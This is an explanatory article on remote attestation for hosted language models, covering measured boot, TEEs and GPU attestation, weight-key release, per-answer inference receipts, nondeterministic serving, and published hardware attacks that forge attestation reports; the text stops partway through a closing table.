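# Remote attestation of deployed AI models with nondeterministic serving

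## What is remote attestation, and what is there to check in an AI service?

In remote attestation, one computer sends another evidence over a network about its hardware and the software it is running. The evidence is a short report containing cryptographic hashes of the programs and data the machine has loaded. A chip in the machine signs the report with a key that the machine's operator should not be able to access.

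Remote attestation has a new use in AI services. A customer who sends a question to a hosted language model gets back little besides text, and can rarely tell from that text alone whether the provider used the model it advertises or a cheaper one.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the reference text for the common hash functions. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit hash, and SHA-384 produces a 384-bit hash. SHA-256 accepts inputs of up to 2^64 bits, or about two million terabytes, far more than any AI model occupies.

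Attestation depends on two properties of these hash functions: changing even one bit of a file almost certainly changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. NIST's *Hash Functions* page lists SHA-256's resistance to this kind of forgery as 256 − L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes, or about 2.2 billion blocks, so L is about 31 and a forger would need about 2^225 operations. Finding any two files that share a hash is easier, because the forger can choose both. This matters if the party that announces the expected hash also makes the file, since it might prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash. For SHA-256, finding such a pair takes about 2^128 operations, which is still infeasible.

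A measurement is a hash that a machine records as it loads code, configuration or data. A reference value is the hash that a checker expects. Comparing the two is simple, but a hash alone doesn't show who computed it, so a dishonest server could copy the hash of an approved model from a public web page and send it.

Digital signatures deal with that problem. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023) explains that the signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer usually hashes the message first and signs the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it, so security depends on keeping that key secret. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported no immediate threat to existing cryptography from the finding behind rumours in November 2026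 that an AI model had secretly broken widely used cryptography. According to the article, the finding concerned newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

### Keeping the key away from the operator

The signing key sits in the hardware because the company running the server could sign any list of hashes it liked if it held the key. *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) describes how AMD does this in its server processors. The manufacturer fuses a secret into the chip, and the attestation mechanism builds on that secret. Such a component is called a hardware root of trust. No lower layer can attest to it, so a checker has to trust the manufacturer that it works as described.

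The other piece of hardware is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a computer designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing its memory. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use TEEs, such as Apple's Secure Enclave, to guard fingerprints and keys. Intel brought TEEs to mass-market processors in 2015. The usual form on cloud servers is now the confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the host's operating system and hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) cannot read the contents. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

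A TEE's isolation protects whatever is inside it, but a remote customer needs attestation to tell what that is.

### One challenge and one reply

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives standard names to the parties in this exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical specifications, issued it as RFC 9334 in January 2023. The attester is the machine being examined. The verifier appraises the attester's report, and the relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. An endorser, typically the chip manufacturer, vouches to the verifier that the attester's hardware can measure and sign correctly. A reference value provider gives the verifier the expected hashes. For an AI service, this provider could be the model's developer, the publisher of the serving software, or both.

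Suppose a hospital wants to send patient notes to a language model on a rented server, and it runs its own verifier. The exchange goes as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number that the server could not have predicted, and sends it to the server.
2. The TEE on the server collects the measurements that it recorded when its software started.
3. The hardware signs the measurements together with the nonce. The result is the attestation report. It usually also covers a public key, with which the hospital can later encrypt its notes so that only this TEE can read them.
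4. The verifier makes three checks: that the signature traces back to the manufacturer's certificate, that the measurements match the reference values, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The hospital, as relying party, sends the notes or refuses.

Without the nonce, a server could record a good report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and replay the old report to every later customer. However, Birkholz and colleagues point out that the nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the number. The measurements may date from a boot weeks earlier, and the state of the machine may change just after the signature.

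A hospital does not have to run the verifier itself. RFC 9334 describes two arrangements. In the "passport" arrangement, the server gets a signed result from an outside verifier and shows it to many relying parties. In the "background check" arrangement, each relying party forwards the report to a verifier of its choice. The passport arrangement is convenient for a service with millions of customers, but they all have to trust the same verifier.

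### How a language model serves a request

The server in the exchange above could have been running a database. Following a single request helps show what a report about an AI service would have to cover.

A language model works on tokens, which are numbered pieces of text, often a word or part of one. The server first converts the prompt into a sequence of token numbers. The prompt normally includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next. *PrefillShare* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole answer Y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, to a prompt X:

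P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X; θ) × P(y₂ | X, y₁; θ) × P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

Here θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Each token depends on the prompt and all the tokens before it.

The model outputs a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Software turns a logit zᵢ into a probability by computing exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature, and dividing by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the software picks the top token more often. By convention, temperature 0 means that the software always picks the token with the highest logit.

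At any other temperature, the software samples a token by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and choosing the token whose share of the probability contains that number. A draw of 0.7 selects the second token at temperature 1 and the first token at temperature 0.5. The sampling seed fixes the sequence of draws, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same text. On real servers, however, the probabilities can shift slightly between runs, which can change the token selected. One different token changes the input to every later step, so the two answers may stay different from that point on.

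The server answers a request in two phases, prefill and decode. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes prefill, in which the server processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass and stores intermediate results in a cache. During decode, the server generates the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step, until the model emits an end token. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. With continuous batching, the common method today, a finished request can leave the batch after any step, and a waiting one takes its place. The other requests in a customer's batch can therefore change from one token to the next, and the customer can neither see nor control them.

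Everything besides the request that can affect an output makes up the serving configuration. Its main standing parts are these:

| Part | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Weights | The base model and any adapter, a small set of extra weights from later training |
| Precision | The number of bits for each weight and intermediate value, including any quantization to save cost |
| Text handling | The tokenizer, and the template that joins the system prompt to the user's text |
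| System prompt | The provider's standing instructions |
| Inference engine | The program that runs the model, such as vLLM or SGLang, with its version, batching and cache options |
| Supporting software | Operating system, drivers and numerical libraries |
| Hardware | The type and number of chips, and the way the engine divides the model among them |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed, and cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens |
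| Filters | Classifiers or rules that block or rewrite requests and answers |

A hash of the weights file covers the first row. If the provider stores the weights in quantized form, the hash also covers part of the second. Checking the other rows requires further measurements.

### Who wants to know what

The parties to an AI service distrust one another for different reasons. A customer may doubt that the model they are billed for is the one that answers, or may worry about who can read their prompts. The model's owner worries about theft of the weights, since anyone who copies them has copied the product. RFC 9334 describes a case in which the model's owner is the relying party and sends the decryption key to a device only after the device has passed attestation. The possible attacker is the customer who bought the device. The host, which rents out the computers, may have to reassure both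 the customer and the model's owner that it could not have read or altered anything. An outside evaluator wants to know that the model under test is the one the public will use, and often wants to keep its test questions from the developer.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a case where several of these interests conflict. A public agency scores grant proposals with a language model and keeps the model and scoring rubric secret, because applicants would otherwise tailor their proposals to them. A rejected applicant may suspect that the agency used the wrong version, that someone edited the proposal before the model read it, or that someone changed the score afterwards. Publishing the model would address the first suspicion, but it would also let applicants tailor their proposals. Attestation instead lets an auditor compare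 hashes while the contents stay secret.

Regulators have a more general interest in checking what providers report. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, distinguishes monitoring, which shows a regulator what happened, from verification, which shows whether the monitoring report is true. The survey expects that providers could comply within two to three years with a rule requiring them to run models inside TEEs and attest to it. The components are already on sale, but the survey found that Google's and Amazon's main model services did not offer TEE execution to customers, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not document it. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model inside a confidential virtual machine, under a public policy naming the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt. Anthropic has published a technical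 design for confidential inference, which Bicakci also cites, but this is not yet a feature that customers can check.

### Three separate questions

Leaving secrecy aside, these parties want to know what the machine loaded, whether a particular output came from it, and whether the model behaves acceptably. A hash can establish only the first, and only if trusted hardware or software computed it over the bytes actually in use and the checker has the right reference value. The checker can then confirm what was loaded by comparing two short strings.

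A valid report that a server loaded the approved model does not prove that the model produced a given output, because the server could pass the customer's request to a different machine. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) therefore uses separate attestations for the model and for each answer. The TEE hashes the weights once, at startup, and reuses that hash. For each answer, it signs a statement that binds the model, the input and the system prompt to the output. Another approach is to rerun a sample of requests elsewhere and compare the results. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) does this on a separate verification server, which must itself be trustworthy. The paper suggests that this server is easier to secure because its code can stay simple and it can run slowly. However, hashes are of little use for the comparison if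 an honest second run can differ by a word, because two almost identical answers have hashes as different as those of unrelated texts.

The same property means that a hash is not evidence of good behaviour. If someone flips the least significant bit of one weight, the model will very probably behave as before. If someone retrains the model to drop its refusals, it may become dangerous. Both changes produce an entirely different hash, and nobody can tell from the new hashes which change was the dangerous one. Bicakci states that attestation of the grant-scoring system does not certify that the model "made a good decision".

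Evidence about behaviour has to come from examining the model, usually by testing it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) observes that red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, cover only known attack patterns and cannot establish whether the model in service is the expected one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) combines evidence of behaviour and identity by running a benchmark inside a TEE and signing a statement that ties the score to the model's hash. A user who later queries the model in a TEE can receive a record linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the response. The hash makes it hard to attach the score to a different model, but how well the score measures safety depends on the benchmark.

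## How does a hash of the model become a report that a customer can check?

The hospital's verifier receives a single signed report, but the server started in stages: firmware, then an operating system, then the serving software, and finally the weights. At each stage, the software that is already running computes a hash of the next component before loading it, a process called measured boot. The hash of the weights is only as reliable as the software that computed it, so the verifier has to check the earlier stages too.

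### From startup to the serving software

A measurement register holds one hash, and a processor has only a few registers, so it cannot store a separate value for every component. Instead, it combines each new measurement with the value already in the register:

R_new = H(R_old || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. The register starts at a fixed value, usually zero. Software can extend the register with this formula but cannot set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it.

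As a toy example, suppose the firmware, kernel and server program hash to 17, 42 and 58. Instead of using the outer hash, we can update the register by tripling its old value, adding the component's hash, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 101.

| What the machine loads, in order | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (17), kernel (42), server program (58) | 17 | 93 | 34 |
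| Firmware (17), server program (58), kernel (42) | 17 | 8 | 66 |
| Altered firmware (71), kernel (42), server program (58) | 71 | 53 | 15 |

Swapping the kernel and the server program changes the final value from 34 to 66. Flipping one bit in the firmware changes its hash to 71, and the register ends at 15 even though the other two components are the same. Under the toy rule, an attacker who loaded the altered firmware could then run an extra program that hashes to 90, which would bring the register from 15 back to 34, but with SHA-384, finding a program that restores the expected value would take about 2^384 attempts.

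The machine also sends an event log, which lists the components and their hashes in loading order, because a wrong final value does not show which component differed. The verifier applies the formula to the listed hashes and checks that the result equals the signed register value. The log needs no signature of its own, because an edited log would give a different result. On Linux, the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can keep such a log for individual files, hashing them as the system opens or runs them.

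In a confidential virtual machine, the processor takes the first measurement before the virtual machine runs any instructions. Intel TDX stores this launch measurement, which covers the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory, in a register called MRTD. Four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, record what starts afterwards. AMD SEV-SNP also takes a launch measurement but has no runtime registers. To record later stages on AMD machines, operators can add a virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This is a software version of the security chip used for measured boot on ordinary computers. If the virtual TPM runs inside the confidential virtual machine, the launch measurement can cover its code.

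A verifier has to check the registers that cover the server program. In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, which proposes a format for signed records of single answers, Tsyrulnikov (2026) notes that on TDX the container platform commonly extends RTMR2 and the application extends RTMR3. MRTD, RTMR0 and RTMR1 describe only the platform underneath. A verifier that checks only those three could accept a genuine, correctly configured machine running the wrong server program.

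Containers, which are programs packaged with their libraries, complicate this further. Cloud operators usually rely on an outside system, Kubernetes, to control which containers each machine starts. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes Confidential Containers, an open-source design that treats Kubernetes as untrusted. The design runs each group of containers in a small confidential virtual machine, which downloads and unpacks the container images inside its own encrypted memory. A container policy can specify which images and commands the virtual machine accepts. If the measurements cover the policy, the hash of that short file limits what the host can start later, even though none of those containers was in memory at launch.

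### Adding the GPU

The CPU's registers cover the CPU's side of the server, but most of a language model's arithmetic takes place on GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes two ways to include them. A designer can attach an ordinary accelerator to the CPU's TEE, but the data then travels to the accelerator unencrypted, which leaves the system open to some attacks. The designer can instead use an accelerator with its own TEE, which keeps decrypted data in private memory, disables debugging features and signs its own attestation report. NVIDIA's Hopper-generation H100 and newer Blackwell GPUs work this way.

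NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacturing and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. The GPU signs a report with this key, and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service compares the report's measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver with a reference integrity manifest, NVIDIA's list of expected values. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* page gives an example for the ConnectX-7 network card, which contains a version number for the measurement format and a 512-bit hash for each of four levels of boot firmware. The manifest leaves out measurements that do not affect the device's security. NVIDIA makes the chip, publishes the reference values and, if the customer uses its service, also checks the report.

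The GPU's report also has to be linked to the CPU's, because two valid reports could come from different machines, for example if an attacker relays one from another machine. Measured software inside the CPU's virtual machine links them by passing the verifier's nonce to the GPU, collecting the signed report, and setting up an encrypted channel to that GPU. The verifier then applies one policy to both sets of evidence, and requires that debug mode is off in the CPU's virtual machine and that confidential computing is on in the GPU.

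Large models need several GPUs. According to NVIDIA, its HGX B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. If a model spans several servers, the operator must also attest each server and protect the network between them.

The available performance figures for these servers are NVIDIA's own. The company ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model at 8-bit precision on a B300 server, with between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.0% to 7.5% with 1,024-token prompts and by 1.0% to 3.6% with 8,192-token prompts. NVIDIA attributes much of the slowdown to a fixed overhead each time the CPU hands work to the GPU, which takes up a larger share of the time when the pieces of work are small. The test used recent changes to the SGLang inference engine and to FlashInfer,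 a library of GPU routines, so an older installation may perform worse. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token among its metrics but published no figures for it. Attestation normally happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests.

### Getting the weights into the report

So far, the report identifies the hardware, operating system and serving software, but it may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program inside the TEE be a generic loader, which receives encrypted weights and decrypts them. The same loader can then serve many models unchanged, but the launch measurement is the same for all of them. A customer who checks only that measurement cannot tell a large model from a small one.

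The loader has to close this gap by hashing the weights as it reads them. It can then extend a runtime register with the hash or put the hash in the report's data field, which software inside the TEE fills before the hardware signs the report. In TDX, this field is 64 bytes. A SHA-256 hash takes up half of it, and software that needs to include more can hash several values together.

In both cases, the hardware measures the loader and the loader measures the weights. A badly written loader could hash one file and run another, and the hardware would still sign a valid report. Tsyrulnikov therefore treats a model hash as output from the server software that a verifier can accept only after examining how that software loads models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids a common mistake by hashing the copy of the data already in protected memory. If the loader hashed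 a file on disk and read it again later, the host could replace the file in between. The loader must also either prevent later model changes or record them.

Developers usually publish large models as many files, so there are several ways to hash a model. Tsyrulnikov's format allows three: hashing a single weights file, joining all the weights files in alphabetical order and hashing the result, or hashing a manifest that lists a separate hash for each file. A manifest can include the tokenizer and configuration files, which also affect the output. The checker has to use the same method as the server, since each gives a different hash for the same model. The reference hash, which the checker compares with the server's, might come from a signed statement by the developer. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, describes signed claims that a named model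 has a particular hash.

Hashing the 140 GB model with 70 billion parameters takes 70 seconds at 2 GB per second. Real systems can be much slower. *Trusted Model Environment* reports 58 seconds for Ministral-8B and 65 seconds for gemma-2-9b, using measurement code written in Python. If those models use two bytes per weight, the rate was a little under 0.3 GB per second, and the 70-billion-parameter model would take between eight and nine minutes. The server hashes the model once per startup, so the delay matters little for a server that runs for weeks, but more for a service that constantly starts new machines to meet demand.

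Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the previous one, so extra processor cores cannot speed up a single hash of the whole file. A Merkle tree removes this limit by having the loader divide the weights into chunks and hash each one separately. The loader then hashes the chunk hashes in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, remains. The report needs to contain only the root.

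The 140 GB model splits into 140,000 chunks of 1 MB each, which gives a tree 18 levels deep. Eight cores that each hash 2 GB per second could finish in about nine seconds if the storage can deliver 16 GB per second. The hashes above the chunks add only about 9 MB to the 140 GB of input.

| | One flat hash | Merkle tree with 1 MB chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 2 GB per second per core | 70 seconds on any number of cores | About 9 seconds on eight cores |
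| Checking one chunk | Requires all 140 GB | Requires the chunk and 18 other hashes, or 576 bytes |
| After a change to one chunk | Hash everything again | Hash one chunk and 18 pairs again |
| What the checker must know | The hash function and file order | Also the chunk size and the way the tree handles leftover chunks |

A tree also suits a model that doesn't fit in the virtual machine's protected memory, because the loader can check each chunk against the root as it arrives and pass it straight to a GPU. The manifest method in Tsyrulnikov's format is in effect a tree with one level, where each file is a chunk. The loader can hash files in parallel, but a change to one weight still means rehashing a whole file.

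Neither method covers what happens to the weights after loading. An inference engine might convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits in memory, or merge several operations into one. Tsyrulnikov points out that such optimizations can make the running model differ numerically from the hashed files. The customer would have to learn about the conversion from the measurements of the engine and its settings.

### Releasing keys only to an attested machine

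A customer can refuse to use a server based on its report, but the model's owner usually wants stronger protection. An owner who sends weights to someone else's data centre can encrypt them and withhold the key until the server passes attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this exchange in four steps.

1. A key management service, outside the server, holds the key to the weights.
2. The program in the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the service. The host passes the messages along but cannot read them.
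3. The program creates a temporary key pair and sends an attestation report that contains the public half.
4. The service verifies the report, encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and returns it. Only the TEE has the private half, so only the TEE can recover the weights key.

A modified server may still have a complete copy of the encrypted files, but it cannot use them.

The paper compares several places to run the key service, and a poor choice could easily undermine this protection. The most convenient place is the cloud provider's key service, in the model owner's account, but an attacker who takes over the administrator's login could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without using a TEE. Running the service on a separate machine avoids that risk, but the owner must then secure a connection over an outside network and write code that checks attestation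 reports correctly, which is difficult. Placing the key service inside the TEE keeps the key in protected memory. Some TEEs have no lasting storage, though, so the owner may have to keep one running continuously to avoid losing the key. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

The Weight Custody Manifest, from September 2026, is an attempt to standardize this exchange. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company. The model's builder signs a list of conditions, and a key broker applies them. Before loading the model, the server requests a single-use challenge from the broker. It then sends back a CPU report, and a GPU report if the conditions require one, which tie together the challenge,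 a measurement of the running software and a temporary key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the weights key for that launch.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE notes that the release decision comes before the first inference request and must remain valid after later software updates. The builder can withdraw access if conditions change. Refusing a new key does not by itself erase one that a running server already holds, so how quickly access ends depends on how often servers have to request a key again.

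The Weight Custody Manifest's public tests are much weaker than a test on real hardware. Its conformance suite runs all 91 checks against made-up certificates and skips the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The quick-start demonstration runs the broker and the server in one Python process with a placeholder key. OPAQUE reports that it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud. Passing the public suite confirms the program's logic, but a builder still needs to test the machines it plans to use. The broker also cannot tell when a valid signature comes from a key that an attacker has extracted from a chip.

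Key release mainly protects the model's owner. It gives a customer some indirect assurance, because a server that runs the genuine weights must have passed the owner's check, but a provider could still answer with a different model. To rule that out, the customer needs to verify the server and then make sure the request reaches it.

Cohere's *Remote Attestation* page describes Model Vault Encrypted, a live service that provides such a report. The confidential virtual machine creates an encryption key pair at startup and puts the public key in the attestation report's data field. A proxy on the customer's side checks the report, then encrypts each request with that key. Cohere's load balancer can pass the request to the right machine but cannot read it. On AMD servers, the proxy sends its own nonce and checks the CPU's evidence itself, but relies on NVIDIA's service to check the GPU's. On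 Intel servers, an Intel service verifies the evidence and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes. If the measurements do not match the approved policy, the proxy refuses to connect.

Cohere's list of measured items includes the firmware, kernel, inference workload, container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but it has no separate entry for the weights. A passing check therefore identifies the exact model only if the measured workload contains the weights or fixes their hash.

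### A receipt for each answer

A startup report and an encrypted connection may be enough for the hospital while it is online. If an auditor asks a year later which model wrote a particular summary, the hospital can answer with an inference receipt, a signed record of one request and one response.

Having the hardware sign every answer would be slower, so the server usually creates a signing key inside the TEE and includes its public half in one hardware-signed report. Software in the TEE can then sign receipts itself with that key. *Trusted Model Environment* compared the two approaches on a task in which several parties ask questions about a private document. Hardware signing added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time, while signing with a key inside the TEE added 0.003% to 0.005%.

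The paper also used a Merkle tree so that the hardware could sign once for many answers instead of signing each one. For customers A, B, C and D, the server hashes each customer's question and answer, builds a tree over the four hashes and has the hardware sign the root. Customer C receives D's hash and the combined hash for A and B. With these and its own question and answer, C can recompute the root without seeing anyone else's text.

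Tsyrulnikov's draft defines a standard format for receipts. It is an individual submission to the IETF from July 2026, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard. The draft has 16 required fields and 2 optional ones. They differ in how far a customer can check them:

| Fields | How a customer can check them |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and response | Hash the saved texts and compare |
| Hash of the model | Compare with a reference value from the developer |
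| Hash of the hardware-signed report, and copies of its registers | Obtain the report, verify its signature, and compare every register |
| Nonce (optional) | Compare with the number that the customer supplied |
| Model name and version, time, running time, memory use | No independent check, because the server software wrote them |

The customer must also confirm that the hardware-signed report contains the public key that verifies the receipt. Otherwise, anyone could create a new key, copy the hash of a genuine report and sign a convincing receipt on an ordinary laptop. The draft prohibits using the receipt key for any other purpose, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for something else as a receipt.

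A receipt can pass every check even if the model didn't produce the response. The request and response hashes identify two pieces of text but don't prove that the model produced one from the other, so dishonest software inside a TEE could obtain an answer elsewhere and sign it. The customer can rule this out only by matching the measurements to code that someone has inspected. Timing is also uncertain, because the hardware-signed report often dates from startup and the receipt's own timestamp comes from the server's clock. An auditor also can't tell from a collection of receipts whether the provider withheld some. The draft suggests combining receipts with an outside log that records when each one arrived and a rule that requires the provider to submit them all.

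The draft also covers only the CPU's attestation, so a receipt from a server with a confidential GPU does not show that the GPU's protections were on. The customer has to check the GPU's report separately.

*Trusted Model Environment* includes more of the serving configuration in its receipts. Its signed statement for an answer is

σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

Here π is the system prompt, σ_in is a signed hash of the private input, and σ_M is the signed hash of the weights, including any adapter. If the provider changes the system prompt, the signed value changes, but an outsider can detect this only if the provider has already published a hash of the approved prompt. Tsyrulnikov's current format has a single request hash, and the server determines what counts as the request, so the hash might not cover a hidden system prompt. The draft lists separate hashes for the system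 prompt and the user's text as a possible addition.

Filters also need receipts, because they can change the text after the model has finished. The system in *Trusted Model Environment* has a second model that looks for leaked private information and rewrites the answer if it finds any. The server signs a separate statement for each of these steps, and each statement refers to the original answer. An auditor can then see whether the customer received the original answer or the rewritten one.

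OPAQUE (2026) announced another format, TRACE, a broader record than Tsyrulnikov's that also covers the policies a system enforced and the tools an AI agent used. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a different approach, a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. This removes the need to trust the server's hardware or code, at about 72 times the GPU cost of ordinary serving.

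### When nobody can reproduce the answer

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested how a receipt-like record might work for AI agents, which take actions as well as write text. Sokolov started with a signed log of what an agent did, who authorized it and what happened. The agent's own software writes this log, so a modified system could produce a well-formed log full of false entries. Sokolov combined the log with attestation under the RATS architecture, using a TPM to sign a report that includes a hash of the action's outcome and a fresh nonce.

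The experiment had four cases. With the expected measurements and a new nonce, the verifier accepted the report. When Sokolov changed the measurement representing the model, the signature remained valid, but the verifier flagged that the registers no longer matched the reference values. It classed a replayed report as expired. It also rejected a forged outcome attached to a genuine report.

The experiment ran on one developer's workstation with a software TPM and a simulated measured boot. The model's "measurement" was a stand-in value rather than the hash of a real model, the agent's log was synthetic, and a minimal program acted as the verifier without checking a manufacturer's certificates. The experiment shows that the steps work together and that the verifier can distinguish the four cases, but it provides no evidence about the security of a real server. Sokolov points to Linux's IMA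 as an existing way to measure an actual model file.

Sokolov's design does not require the model to give the same answer twice. Suppose the hospital submits the same patient notes twice and receives summaries that differ by a sentence. The two receipts contain different response hashes, and both can be valid because each records what the server signed on that occasion. If someone later edits either summary, its hash will no longer match the one in its receipt, regardless of how the software chose the tokens.

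The hospital loses the ability to confirm an answer by running the model again. To make an exact rerun possible, Sokolov would record the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator, and fix the entire numerical pipeline. Tsyrulnikov considers adding the temperature and seed to a later version of the receipt. A customer could then reject a receipt that listed the wrong settings. But the customer generally could not confirm that the server had used the right ones by recomputing the answer, because production accelerators do not give bit-identical results from run to run. The customer would still rely on the measured server code to report its settings accurately.

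## How far can a signed report be trusted?

Suppose every check by the hospital's verifier succeeds. The hospital can conclude that the approved software is handling its notes only if four assumptions also hold:

- Nobody has taken the signing key out of the hardware.
- The hardware recorded the measurements correctly.
- The hospital's connection ends inside the machine that produced the report.
- Nothing relevant has changed since the machine took the measurements.

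Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published ways to steal signing keys, falsify measurements and redirect attested connections. A service can also change after measurement without an attacker, because providers routinely alter running services.

### Stolen signing keys

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, October 2025) showed that someone with physical access to a server can extract the key that Intel's attestation reports depend on. The researchers observed the server's memory traffic with equipment that cost under $1,000, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The Intel server was fully updated, and Intel's own status check classed it as trusted. With the key, the researchers could use a processor with no TEE protection to sign a report listing any software they liked.

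They also extracted a signing key on AMD's newest servers, but it belonged to a program inside a confidential virtual machine and was not the key that signs AMD's reports. Such a theft still matters for an AI service because the key that signs inference receipts normally sits in the same encrypted memory.

In one demonstration, the team ran a language model application without protection and still passed NVIDIA's check by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Software is supposed to tie the CPU and NVIDIA reports to one machine, but a forged CPU report can list that software even if it never ran.

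A provider could use one stolen key to sign reports for every server in a data centre, although a careful verifier might notice. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one processor's identifier. Reports signed with the stolen key would therefore all have the same identifier. An auditor who sees all the reports could spot the duplicates, but a customer who sees only one could not.

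### False measurements

An attacker can also make the hardware sign a false measurement without attacking the key. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) demonstrated this on Intel TDX with a small device, built from $159 of parts, that makes the processor read out-of-date memory. Someone has to visit the server once to install the device, which takes minutes, and the attacker does the rest in software.

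The researchers started a virtual machine, replaced its launch measurement with that of an approved machine, and obtained a valid report. A backdoored server could pass attestation this way. TDX's optional, stricter memory protection mode limits some of the researchers' other attacks but does not prevent the forgery. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

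Forged reports of this kind can come only from a server that contains the device, whereas someone with a stolen signing key can forge reports anywhere. The difference hardly matters to a model owner worried about theft, because a key service that accepts a single false report releases the key that decrypts the weights.

TEE.fail and DDRop both require physical access to the server. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged AMD reports with software alone in *FABRICKED*. They needed control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, which a cloud operator already has. AMD's documentation classes both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should have withstood the attack. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*). The host could also switch a customer's virtual machine into debug mode after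 attestation and read its memory, and software inside the virtual machine would not detect the change.

The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, but the details became public only in April 2026. For about eight months, customers had no public reason to doubt reports from the affected machines. AMD has since issued firmware updates. Signing keys change with each such update, as Sakurai notes, so a verifier can refuse reports from machines with the old firmware. This works only if the operator installs the update and the verifier's policy requires the new firmware.

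XCA's *Mior* (2026), a page by the researchers behind a series of related attacks, describes another software-only method of forging AMD reports besides Fabricked. Khandelwal covered it in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* in November 2026. The series' focus on AMD is only weak evidence that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues gave up on analysing Intel's equivalent checks because they are proprietary and undocumented.

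### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD have treated physical attacks as out of scope, but AMD has acted on software-only attacks. After TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) stated that the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also called the attack out of scope. According to SC Media, both companies gave the same answer to DDRop. AMD patched Fabricked, a software-only attack that its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports that AMD also accepted the paper's related software-only attack as in scope.

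| Attack | What the attacker needs | Hardware affected | Fix |
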